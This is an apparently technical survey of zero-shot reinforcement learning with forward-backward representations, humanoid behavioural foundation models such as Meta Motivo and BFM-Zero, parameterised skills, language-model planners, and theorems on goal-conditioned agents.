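If the reward per step is 1 for sitting and 3 for standing, moving up is worth 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4. If the reward is 5 for sitting and 0 for standing, moving up is worth 5. The second calculation needs no new experience, because M depends on the policy and the physics but not on the reward.

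But this only evaluates a policy. Under the second reward, the humanoid should stay seated once it sits, which would give M = (0, 2, 0) and a value of 10. The agent therefore needs successor measures for many policies and a way to find the right policy for each reward.

### One code for the task and the policy

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, provide both. Each policy in a family has a code z, a list of d numbers. A forward network F and a backward network B also output lists of d numbers, and training makes

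M^π_z(s′|s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, and FᵀB is the same multiply-and-sum score that Eysenbach and colleagues used in contrastive learning. Their score was the logarithm of a ratio. Apart from a constant, FᵀB is a similar ratio without the logarithm, equal to how often the policy visits s′ divided by how often s′ occurs in the data.

Putting this into the formula for the value gives

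Q_r(s,a) ≈ Σ_s′ F(s,a,z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s,a,z)ᵀ E[B(s) r(s)],

where E is an average over the training data. The reward function appears only inside E[B(s) r(s)], so this list can serve as the code:

z = E[B(s) r(s)].

The value of an action is then F(s,a,z)ᵀz, and the policy π_z takes the action with the highest value. The code z for a new reward is the average of B(s) over a sample of recorded states, with each B(s) multiplied by the reward at s. For reaching a state g, the code is z = B(g), because a reward earned only at g gives a multiple of B(g), and multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

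The three-state humanoid is an example of the full-rank case, where z has as many entries as there are states. Suppose each posture makes up a third of the data, and B returns (3, 0, 0) for lying, (0, 3, 0) for sitting and (0, 0, 3) for standing. The average E[B(s) r(s)] is then the list of the three rewards, and F(s,a,z) is the successor measure. The table shows the choice the humanoid faces while sitting.

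| Rewards = z | Action | F(sitting, action, z) | Value Fᵀz |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 3) | move up | (0, 0, 2) | 6 |
| (0, 1, 3) | stay | (0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (0, 5, 0) | move up | (0, 1, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 5, 0) | stay | (0, 2, 0) | 10 |

The humanoid stands up with the first reward and stays seated with the second. F for moving up differs between the two rewards because the policy behaves differently afterwards. Under (0, 5, 0), the humanoid would sit straight back down.

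*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2021 theorem behind the method. If the factorisation is exact and every policy π_z takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, then the policy for any bounded reward is optimal, so the usual policy improvement step of switching to higher-valued actions would change nothing.

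To train without rewards, the program draws a random code z, a recorded step from s to s′ and an unrelated recorded state s⁺. It moves F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺) towards γF(s′,a′,z)ᵀB(s⁺), where a′ is the action π_z takes at s′. It also raises F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′), the score of the state the agent reached. This is the backward update of Q-learning, applied to future states instead of rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free" because each random z stands for some reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out that F and the policy determine each other, so the training target moves as the agent learns, which complicates training.

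The code z is a task parameter that selects a policy from a family, much as a target's coordinates select a dart throw. The agent learns what the entries of z mean, whereas people chose the coordinates. This allows far more varied commands, but a person can no longer tell what task a command specifies by reading it.

### Meta Motivo and the need for human motion

Plain forward-backward training gives good policies for many rewards on simple simulated bodies, but a humanoid is much harder. Random movements leave it on the floor, so its data contain almost no walking. The code also has too few entries to capture every possible policy, and the training objective does not favour useful policies over useless ones. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that under these conditions the models tend to collapse to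 a few policies that do poorly on the tasks people care about.

Their remedy was to train a simulated humanoid, Meta Motivo, to stay close to human movement. They used 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing household activities. The recordings have no task labels and contain only body positions, not the actions that produced them. Training combines them with practice in the simulator:

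1. Each recording gets a code, the average of B over its frames. This is the code of a reward that pays equally for every frame.
2. The agent acts in the simulator under codes from three sources: recordings, single states it has visited, and random draws.
3. A second network, the discriminator D(s,z), learns to tell frames of the recording with code z from states the agent visits under the same code.
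4. The agent receives an extra reward of log[D/(1 − D)]. If the discriminator gives a state a 90 per cent chance of being from the recording, the reward is about 2.2. At 10 per cent it is −2.2.
5. The policy learns to raise F(s,a,z)ᵀz + αQ_D(s,a,z), where Q_D is the expected future sum of the extra reward and α sets its weight.

Because the discriminator receives z, the agent gets little reward for a convincing jump when z represents a bow. Without z as an input to the discriminator, the agent imitated particular motions less well but did about as well on rewards. Removing Fᵀz from the policy's objective hurt both, so Meta Motivo doesn't rely on imitation alone. Practice in the simulator also mattered, since an agent trained only on the 30 million recorded steps of an earlier Meta Motivo run did substantially worse, even though those steps included plenty of successful movement.

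Tirinzoni and colleagues tested their agent on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 motions that were not in the training set. To track a motion, the agent receives a new code at every step, computed from the next few frames. The table compares this agent with several others. TD3, a standard algorithm, was trained separately on each reward or pose, and PHC, a motion-tracking method, was trained on each motion it was tested on. Goal-TD3 is a goal-conditioned policy, and ASE is an earlier agent that also accepts any reward.

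| Agent | Average return on 45 rewards | Poses reached (%) | Test motions tracked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, one agent per task | 250 | 98 | – |
| PHC, one agent per motion | – | – | 94 |
| Goal-TD3 | – | 44 | 91 |
| ASE | 106 | 22 | 40 |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million weights | 152 | 48 | 83 |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million weights | 180 | 66 | 84 |

The most impressive result is in tracking. The smaller model followed 83 per cent of both the training motions and the new ones, so it hadn't simply memorised recordings. It was much further behind the specialists on poses and rewards, probably because a motion specifies what to do at every step, while with a pose or a reward the agent has to work out the movement itself. The larger model narrowed the gap on poses and rewards but hardly improved at tracking.

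The returns understate how well Meta Motivo did what people wanted. Fifty people watched clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 attempting the same tasks. They judged that the two solved similar shares of the reward tasks, despite TD3's higher returns, and found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of them and TD3 in 4 per cent. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify graceful movement, which Meta Motivo learned from the motion data. This helps with the problem of the humanoid that vaulted a wall because its command named only a destination. However, the preference for human movement comes from the training data, so a person can't switch it off by changing the command.

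Relying on motion recordings also limits the agent. Meta Motivo struggled with tasks very different from the recordings, such as moving along the ground. It senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or pick anything up. Unlike vision-language-action models, it can't take instructions in words directly.

### BFM-Zero on a physical robot

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the method to a Unitree G1, a physical humanoid with 29 motorised joints. They trained a policy entirely in simulation, using 40 long motion recordings, and then ran it on the robot without further training. To prepare the policy for real hardware, they varied the simulated masses and friction, pushed the simulated robot and added noise to its sensors. The policy received only readings the real robot would have, including those from the last few steps, while the networks that evaluated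 its actions received the full simulated state.

Training also penalised straining joints, jerky actions and slipping feet. Removing these penalties barely changed the scores in simulation, and sometimes improved them, but it made the physical robot highly unstable. This is a good reason to be cautious about all results from simulated bodies alone.

Li and colleagues measured how closely the robot tracked six motions, including two dances, a march and several kinds of walking. Their error measure is the distance between the 29 actual joint angles and the 29 target angles, treated as two points in a 29-dimensional space. It averaged 1.14 radians on the robot and 0.80 in the randomised simulation, so the error was over 40 per cent higher on the robot. Li and colleagues call the difference only 0.0117 radians per joint, but they seem to have got this figure by dividing by 29. If the errors are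 spread evenly over the joints, the right divisor is the square root of 29, about 5.4, which gives a typical error of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 8.5 in simulation. That is still accurate enough for a recognisable dance, and part of the difference may come from the robot's random starting pose.

The evidence for poses and rewards on the physical robot is a set of demonstrations without success rates. The robot moved smoothly through a series of target poses and got as close as it could to one that was physically impossible. It followed rewards for walking speed, wrist height and pelvis height, and it walked backwards with its arms raised when given the sum of two rewards. When someone dragged it to the ground during a pose, it stood up and resumed the pose. These demonstrations show that one policy can follow three very different kinds of command on real hardware, but not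 how reliably.

Li and colleagues compute the code z from a random sample of recorded states, so the same reward can produce a different code each time, which can make the robot's behaviour unreliable. In simulation, a few of the codes for a reward for standing still led to very poor behaviour. On the physical robot, different samples for one arm-raising reward produced visibly different movements. Li and colleagues present these as a varied set of good solutions, which may be true, but a user who repeats a command usually expects the same response.

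Results on new commands were mixed. In simulation, the tracking error on 175 motions from another dataset was about the same as on the training motions. On 10 new poses, the error was a third higher than on poses from the training data, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may differ in difficulty.

### Short codes and missing data

The optimality theorem assumes an exact factorisation, which in general requires z to have as many entries as there are states. A real humanoid has infinitely many states, so any practical code loses information. Suppose that in the three-state example z had only two entries and B gave sitting and standing the same output. A reward for sitting and a reward for standing would then produce the same z, and the humanoid would behave the same way for both.

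Li and colleagues tested different code lengths in BFM-Zero. As they raised the length from 32 to 512 numbers, the tracking error on test motions fell from 1.40 to 0.92 and the average return rose from 214 to 307. At 1,024 numbers, tracking improved slightly more but the return dropped to 252. After a direct search for better codes, the 1,024-number version matched or beat shorter ones on selected tasks. Its policies were therefore good enough, but calculating the right code from a reward had become harder.

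Poor data can also lead the network to give far too high a value to actions that never occur in the data, because training requires estimates for those actions too. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies such extrapolation errors as a risk of learning from fixed datasets. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) demonstrates them in a maze, where the predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, even though the resulting policies earned low returns.

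Jeen's remedy is to penalise high values for actions outside the data. In one test, the agent had to learn to reach two separate goals from a dataset that contained no leftward moves. The ordinary method reached neither goal, while the version with the penalty reached both using moves in the dataset. Versions with the penalty also scored better overall across a range of simulated bodies, and their advantage grew as the amount of data shrank. The penalty can't supply missing experience. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the coverage of the data, along with the length of the code, as determining the quality of the representation.

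Uneven data can also distort the code, z, after training. The formula for z averages over recorded states, so a short code reproduces the reward best where the agent has the most data. If 95 per cent of the recorded states lie near the centre of a room and the reward depends on details at the edge, z may miss those details. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained networks to estimate how often each candidate policy would visit a state, relative to how often that state appears in the data. The method reweights the recorded rewards accordingly and adjusts z to raise the estimated return, without collecting new experience.

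On 16 tasks with simulated bodies, this raised the average return from 593 to 627. On eight OGBench datasets, success rose only from 45 to 47 per cent, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. On individual datasets, plain forward-backward learning reached 95 per cent in the ant's medium maze with long recordings, level with the best goal-conditioned methods in the original OGBench study. But it reached only 31 per cent with one cube, compared with 68 for the best of those methods, and 0 on the 9-button puzzle, compared with 95. The two studies may differ in details, but gaps this large suggest that an agent prepared for any reward can be much worse at rearranging objects than one trained only to reach goals.

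### Changed surroundings and unreliable sensors

A successor measure describes one set of physical rules. If the data come from several environments and the agent can't tell which one it is in, F averages over them. Suppose going left reaches the goal in half of the recorded layouts and going right reaches it in the other half. Both actions then get the same score, although only one works in any given layout. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues found that the plain method did no better than random movement in two of their environments (*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, 2025).

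They added a network that takes a short stretch of random exploration in the current environment and summarises how that environment works. F receives the summary as an extra input. In a second version, training also samples the codes z near the summary, so that policies for different environments occupy different regions of the code space. The table gives scores on layouts and wind directions that were absent from training.

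| Method | Four rooms, new layouts | Point in a maze, new layouts | Ant in wind, new directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forward-backward | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 |
| With summary | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 |
| With summary and separated codes | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 |
| With the environment's identity number | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 |

An agent that received an identity number for each environment did very well in the training environments but failed in new ones, because an unfamiliar number gave it no information about them. The improvement therefore depends on working out the rules from experience. This is better evidence of generality than the earlier maze experiments, which never tested a trained agent in a new layout. However, the agent needs some exploration before it can act, and random exploration may reveal too little in a more complicated environment.

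Unreliable sensors create two separate problems. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) tested them by adding noise to different parts of the system. Noisy inputs to F and the policy make the agent misjudge its situation, while noisy inputs to B make it compute the wrong z and so pursue the wrong task, however well it moves. Performance fell in both cases. Giving each network a memory of the last 32 observations and actions improved scores over versions without memory when the simulated sensors were noisy or briefly cut out, and when the mass and damping of the bodies changed without notice.

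### Objectives that no reward can express

Rewards in this framework add up over time, and for any such reward at least one optimal policy is deterministic. But some objectives need randomness. Bagatella and colleagues give the example of a world with one state and two actions, where the aim is to use both actions equally often. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action can't do this under any reward. The same difficulty can arise when an agent has to explore widely or copy the varied behaviour of another agent.

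Their version of the method gives the agent a bonus for randomness during training, so the family includes random policies as well as deterministic ones. The length of z controls how random the behaviour is: at length zero every action is equally likely, and near length one the agent almost always takes the best action. For a new objective, a program tries 1,024 codes, estimates where each policy would spend its time and chooses the code with the best score. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, the family contains a nearly optimal policy for any objective that depends smoothly on how the agent divides its time between states and actions. The proof doesn't guarantee that a search will find that policy.

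In a simple test world, the new version scored 0.90 for exploration against 0.37 for the ordinary one, and both scored 0.99 on standard rewards. With a constraint on behaviour, it scored 0.65 against 0, but the three runs varied so much that this figure means little. On a simulated walking body, a measure of how widely the agent spread its time over states and actions rose from 9.9 to 18.0. The same measure for states alone rose only from 12.6 to 14.0, so most of the gain came from more varied actions.

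### Better policies than the code retrieves

When a pretrained agent does badly on a reward, it may lack the skill, or the formula for z, the code that selects a policy, may have given the wrong one. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by freezing the policy network and searching only over z. One of its methods tries several codes close to the original, runs each for 100 or 250 steps from the same starting state, and moves towards those that produce more reward than the others.

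Across 64 tasks and four kinds of pretrained agent, searching over z improved performance by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. On Meta Motivo's reward tasks, the gain was about 40 per cent after 20 episodes. The better policies were already in the family, but the command had not selected them. For these agents, the range of available behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward can control it. Sikchi and colleagues also trained again on the reward as the code represents it, and then on the true reward. The true reward gave consistently better results, which suggests that the code had lost important parts of the task.

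Adjusting all the weights of the humanoid's policy worked far worse than searching over z. It destroyed the existing skills within a few updates, and the agent did not recover quickly. The most dependable search method, however, must return the agent to arbitrary earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a physical robot. Another method avoids these resets by training a small network to correct the value estimates, but its performance sometimes dropped before it improved.

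Searching for a code in a simulator can still help a real robot. Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram load to the G1's torso and commanded it to stand on one leg. With the original code, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. With a code from a search that rewarded keeping the right foot off the ground, it stayed up for more than 15 seconds, without any change to its policy's weights.

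## Building longer tasks from parameterised skills

A pretrained humanoid can walk backwards or raise its arms on command, but something else has to decide which command comes next. Hierarchical agents leave that decision to a higher level, which treats a whole skill as one action. The higher level may be a learned policy, a language model or a plan written by a person.

### Skills as actions

The higher level needs to know when a skill can start and when it has finished. The standard description of such a skill is an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts,

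⟨I, π, β⟩,

where I is the set of states in which the skill may start, π is its policy, and β(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. A skill for crossing a doorway might start on the square in front of the door, take the agent through, and stop on the other side. If π also receives the direction of crossing, one option works for every doorway.

The higher level can learn values for options much as it would for single movements. If option o runs for k steps and stops in state s′, the estimate Q(s,o) moves towards

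r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k max_o′ Q(s′,o′).

This is an n-step return whose length depends on the skill, so options shorten the horizon much as subgoals do for agents that learn from fixed datasets.

Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, gave a formal account of agents that choose both a skill and its parameters. An agent that has learned to kick a ball to any position τ, for example, can use that parameterised skill as the action kick-to(τ). The full set of actions is

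A = ∪_a {(a, x) : x ∈ X_a},

where a is one of a few distinct actions and X_a is the set of parameters it accepts. In their simulated football game, kick-to takes two coordinates, while shoot-goal takes only a position along the goal line. The policy first picks the action and then its parameters:

π(a,x|s) = π^d(a|s) π^a(x|s).

Choosing an action and setting its parameters are hard to learn together because the value of shooting, for example, depends on how well the agent aims. Masson and colleagues' algorithm, Q-PAMDP, alternates between learning ω, the weights that choose the action, and θ, the weights that set its parameters. With θ fixed, shooting behaves like one ordinary action whose outcome is an average over the places the agent would aim, so Q-learning can look for the best ω. The algorithm then improves θ with ω fixed, and repeats.

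Write J(θ,ω) for the expected return and H(θ) for the return with the best ω for that θ. By the chain rule,

dH/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂ω)(dω/dθ).

At the best ω, ∂J/∂ω is zero, so the last term vanishes and the agent can improve its aim as if its choice of action were fixed. Masson and colleagues prove that the alternation reaches a local optimum if the search over θ does and Q-learning always finds the best ω. But a local optimum can be poor. Suppose the agent would score 10 per cent of the time by shooting with its current aim, 60 per cent by shooting with good aim, and 20 per cent by dribbling first. It will mostly dribble, so it will get little practice at aiming.

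In the football game, a striker faces one keeper and has to shoot past him on the left from some positions and on the right from others. A single smooth rule would average the two and send the ball at the keeper. Da Silva and colleagues had the same problem with darts and used a classifier that learned the split from data. Masson and colleagues made the split by hand, with separate actions for shooting left and right. Q-PAMDP scored in about 35 per cent of episodes, compared with 15 per cent for direct policy search, which optimised θ and ω together, and 20 per cent for learning only the choice of action, with the parameters left at their initial values. In Platform, a game of running, hopping over enemies and leaping over gaps, two versions of Q-PAMDP covered 50 and 65 per cent of the course, compared with 10 per cent for direct search and 40 per cent with fixed parameters.

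Later agents do much better on both games. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) criticises early methods like Q-PAMDP for not exploiting how parameters depend on the action. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar, 2026) reports an agent, HYLI, that completes the Platform course and scores in 77 per cent of football episodes. HYLI trains inside a learned model of the game. At every imagined state it tries each action for one step and improves that action's parameters, so the parameters of rarely chosen actions are still trained. In the football game, replaying rare successes more often raised the success rate from 24 to 67 per cent, and adding the one-step training of every action raised it to 76. A trained HYLI makes only three to six decisions per football episode, so the football results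 are weak evidence about long tasks.

### Unseen pairs and longer lists

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could carry out combinations of instructions it had never practised. The agent saw a Minecraft world through a small camera image. Its skill received a verb (visit, pick up or transform) and one of seven object types, and learned to signal when it had finished. Training covered only some verb-object pairs.

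The network turns each pair into a list of numbers φ. An extra objective makes the difference between two objects the same whatever the verb, by penalising

‖[φ(visit, pig) − φ(visit, sheep)] − [φ(pick up, pig) − φ(pick up, sheep)]‖².

If the network encodes "visit pig" as (1, 0), "visit sheep" as (1, 2) and "pick up pig" as (4, 0), the penalty is zero only when it encodes "pick up sheep" as (4, 2). The policy can then handle "pick up sheep", a new pair, by combining a familiar verb with a familiar object. Two other terms stop the network from giving every task the same code.

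| New task | Success without analogies (%) | Success with analogies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen pair of verb and object | 34.8 | 99.5 |
| "Interact with" an unseen target | 2.2 | 99.7 |
| Unseen number of repetitions | 24.9 | 94.5 |

These gains are very large, but they depend on information the researchers supplied. For "interact with", the agent had to pick up some objects and transform others, and nothing in its training revealed which group a new target belonged to. Oh and colleagues provided the groups by allowing analogies only within each one. The result shows that a network can use these groups when researchers provide them, but it doesn't show that a network can discover them itself.

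They then trained a controller to read a list of instructions and call the skill. After training on lists of 4, it completed lists of 20 in 75 per cent of attempts when the instructions were familiar and 56 per cent when they were new. The controller completed 95 per cent of its training lists, which is about 98.7 per cent per instruction. At that rate it would complete 77 per cent of lists of 20, so the longer lists caused almost no failures beyond those expected from having more instructions. With new instructions, the success rate was about 97.1 per cent per instruction, or roughly twice as many errors.

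The controller also learned to interrupt a skill when a bonus box appeared at random, deal with the box and return to its place in the list. A version that could switch skills only after finishing one completed 31 per cent of the training lists and none of the lists of 20, because it kept searching for boxes that weren't there. A controller without skills, which chose every movement itself, completed 1 per cent of the training lists.

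### Language models as planners

A language model can serve as the higher level without any training on the task. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*, using MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and fight. Every 100 steps, the model receives a description of the battlefield and returns a list of skills with parameters, such as harvesting the mineral at (0, 0). People wrote the code for all five skills, including the conditions for starting and stopping them. At each step, the program recalculates every active skill from the current state and uses only its first action, since the opponent may have moved.

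With GPT-4o as the planner and no worked examples, the system outscored four of five standard game-playing programs. When Cui and colleagues gave another model, Qwen2-72B, expert tips and two worked examples, it also outscored the fifth, the winner of a 2020 competition. The examples came from the main test map, so this result is weaker evidence of planning in an unfamiliar game.

Eight language models also played against each other with the same five skills. GPT-4o won 84 per cent of its 70 games and DeepSeek V2.5 won 19 per cent. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the spread in win rates still shows how much performance depends on the planner when the skills are fixed.

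A separate policy, rather than the planner, can choose a skill's parameters. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model plans with a library of skills, each with its own learned policy for choosing details such as a grasp pose or a pulling distance. The language model therefore needs less knowledge of grasping, which it may lack.

A planner can also fail because the skills accept too few kinds of command. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picked up a corn cob when its planner told it to grasp a screw. The planner detected the mistake, told the robot to let go and repeated the command, but the robot picked up the corn again and later a mushroom. The planner could give the robot only subtask commands, and the policy couldn't identify a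 screw.

To fix this, they trained a vision-language-action model on six styles of command: whole tasks, subtasks, small motions such as "move left", paths for the gripper, points in the camera image, and combinations of these. A planner can now indicate the screw by marking a point in the image instead of naming it. They used other models to relabel an existing set of robot demonstrations, turning 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands.

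When a person gave the commands, with at least two seconds between changes, the robot succeeded in nearly all trials. Among the command styles, points and paths worked best for objects whose names were missing from the training data, while small motions worked best for instructions about left and right.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the person with a model trained to reason about the scene and issue commands. Success averaged 84.6 per cent, compared with 50.5 for OpenVLA and 61.3 for π0.5 without a planner. Much of this gain probably came from the reasoning, since an earlier system that reasons within a single model scored 77.5 on the same tasks. The better test of the command styles used an off-the-shelf planner on multi-step tasks. It completed 84 per cent of the steps with most of the styles available and 64 per cent when it could command only subtasks. This 20-point gap is about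 three times its standard error, so the extra styles clearly helped.

Some commands remain imprecise even with more styles. When told to "move left", the robot usually moves left and down towards something it could pick up. This helps when there is one object on the left, but if there are two, it is unclear which one the command refers to. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the planner, which does not account well for what the policy can do. For example, a planner may correctly select the next object, but the robot picks up the one it has just put down.

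### How errors add up over a chain

Even with a perfect plan, a long task fails if any of its skills fails. If each skill succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before it, a chain of n skills succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per skill | 3 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

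A skill that works 95 per cent of the time is good by the standards of most robot experiments, but a task that needs ten such skills in a row succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time.

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, measured such a chain on a simulated robot arm. They trained separate policies to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it, using hand-designed rewards and stopping conditions. When chained, the policies succeeded at rates of 0.956, 0.912 and 0.985, each measured only over attempts that reached that stage. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.86 for the whole chain.

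A single policy trained on the whole task averaged 0.914, so the chain did not improve final performance. The chain did need less training, about 195,000 steps against 292,000, and its results were more consistent. One of the 15 single-policy runs failed completely, which means the other 14 averaged about 0.98.

In theory, allowing one retry per skill would raise a skill's success rate from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and that of a chain of ten such skills from 60 to about 98 per cent. This assumes that the robot notices each failure, can return to a suitable position, and is no more likely to fail the second time. Nouri and colleagues allowed retries when they reused the chain for stacking cubes, but the arm still lifted the cube in only 85.6 per cent of episodes. The comparison is loose because the setting had changed in other ways too, but a fixed policy that retries from much the same position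 will often repeat its mistake.

### When one skill ends where the next cannot start

The success rate of a skill tested alone can also be the wrong number to multiply. Let G_i be the set of states in which skill i counts as finished. A chain is sound only if

G_i ⊆ I_(i+1),

so that every acceptable ending is a possible start for the next skill. Someone who trains "pick up the cup" by itself has no reason to care how the robot holds it. If the robot takes the cup by the rim from above, the skill has succeeded, but the arm can't then tilt the cup to pour.

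Yu, Dabhi and colleagues (*ManiSkillFormer*, 2026) tested a two-armed robot with and without planning each grasp to suit the movement that follows. Planning ahead raised success at pouring from 59 to 82 per cent. On an 11-step task that included pouring, the robot completed 5 of 10 trials with planning and 1 of 10 without it. Ten trials are few, but the pattern across tasks supports their explanation that the grasp affects the next movement. Both versions did equally well on two long tasks made only of picking and placing, where the grasp matters less. Using one policy for every phase doesn't remove the problem either. In *UniCross* (2026), one policy controls a robot hand as it grasps, moves and then turns or slides an object, and the last phase still succeeds less often when it follows the others than when tested alone.

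One remedy is to train the skills so that each ends where the next can start. In skill chaining, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, the agent trains each new skill to reach the region where an existing skill can start, so it builds the chain backwards from the goal. Nouri and colleagues worked forwards, training each arm skill from states where the previous one had ended. Grasping and lifting then did almost as well in the chain as alone. If they had matched their separate scores, the chain would have scored about 0.89 instead of 0.858, a difference within the margin of error.

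Other systems correct mismatches between skills while the robot is running. The method in *SkillWeave* (2026) steers the end of one skill towards states where demonstrations of the next began, with a time limit in case it can't reach them. *MoMaStage* (2026) describes a graph of which skills can follow which, along with simple movements, such as pulling the arm back, that can bridge a mismatch. The timing of the switch also matters, so the agent in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) estimates when a skill is complete, then discards its pending movement and observes the scene again under the new instruction. All these methods work best when a small adjustment is enough to reach the right ending, whereas a robot holding the cup by the rim has to put it down and start again.

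### Generality, or a harder job for the planner?

The argument for composing skills is that an agent can then carry out far more sequences of tasks than it could practise. Oh and colleagues' 3 verbs and 7 objects give 21 tasks, which can form about 10²⁶ different lists of 20. An agent can practise all 21 tasks but not every list. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robots that tidy up after an experiment. On this reasoning, the data they need grows with the number of skills instead of the number of messes. This assumes that the skills are sufficient to clean up every mess.

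That assumption is the main limit on generality. Composition lets an agent order and combine its skills in new ways, often very many, but gives it no new movements. All 10²⁶ lists use the same 21 behaviours. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has a fixed set of skills, and Cui and colleagues say their hand-written skills are an obstacle to moving beyond one game.

It can also hide how much of the work people have done. In a second experiment, Nouri and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a point and to cross a doorway, then tested it on new layouts of four rooms. It reached the goal in 55.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 2 per cent for a single policy that had five times as much training. But a person had written a plan for every layout, and the single policy had neither the plan nor the rewards for intermediate steps. The experiment is good evidence that the two skills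 transfer to new rooms, but not that the agent can plan its own route.

Finer commands, such as "move left" or a target location, let a planner produce behaviour that has no name in the skill library, but the planner then has to estimate distances, detect mistakes and account for how the policy tends to behave. This can still be worthwhile, because a language model's training text includes a great deal about what to do before pouring a drink, and robot recordings are an expensive way to teach the same thing.

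Composition has a clearer advantage for controllability, because people can inspect the intermediate commands. Nouri and colleagues traced 20 of their first arm chain's 64 failures to reaching, 38 to grasping and 6 to lifting, which shows where more training would help. This record doesn't show whether the planner misinterpreted the original instruction, because the robot may successfully carry out every step of the wrong plan.

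None of these systems can yet extend its own library when a plan needs a skill that the library lacks. Nouri and colleagues kept the three arm skills unchanged and trained a fourth for placing, which raised the arm's success rate at stacking cubes from zero to 72 per cent of episodes. The researchers themselves identified the missing skill and designed its reward.

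## Theorems on goal-conditioned agents

Unlike an experiment on one agent in one setting, a theorem covers every agent that meets its assumptions, however that agent was built or trained. Three recent theorems bear on generality and controllability. They concern what an agent must know about its world to succeed at many goals, whether "reach the goal" has a single meaning, and which outcomes an agent tends to choose when it could be given almost any command. All three describe idealised worlds, so their relevance depends on how closely real agents fit the assumptions.

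### What a competent agent must know

Model-free training, such as Q-learning, teaches an agent which actions work without any step that predicts the next state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an agent trained this way must learn a predictive model of its world to succeed at a wide enough range of goals.

The theorems apply to a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving from state s to s′ after action a. The agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities.

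A goal is a sequence of conditions on states and actions, each of which must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The number of conditions is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. The policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

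√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The table gives this bound for P = 0.5.

| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The error bound of 0.71 is uninformative, because no estimate between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 away from 0.5. But for long tasks, even a poor agent needs an accurate model. At depth 1,001, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must estimate the probability to within 0.07.

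The bound is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be 0.015, so the agent may treat something that happens once in a hundred tries as impossible.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push. A person who doesn't know this probability tells the robot to do one of two things. It can whistle, then push the door ten times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times. Or it can flash a light, then push ten times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only decision is which bet to take, and its first action reveals that decision.

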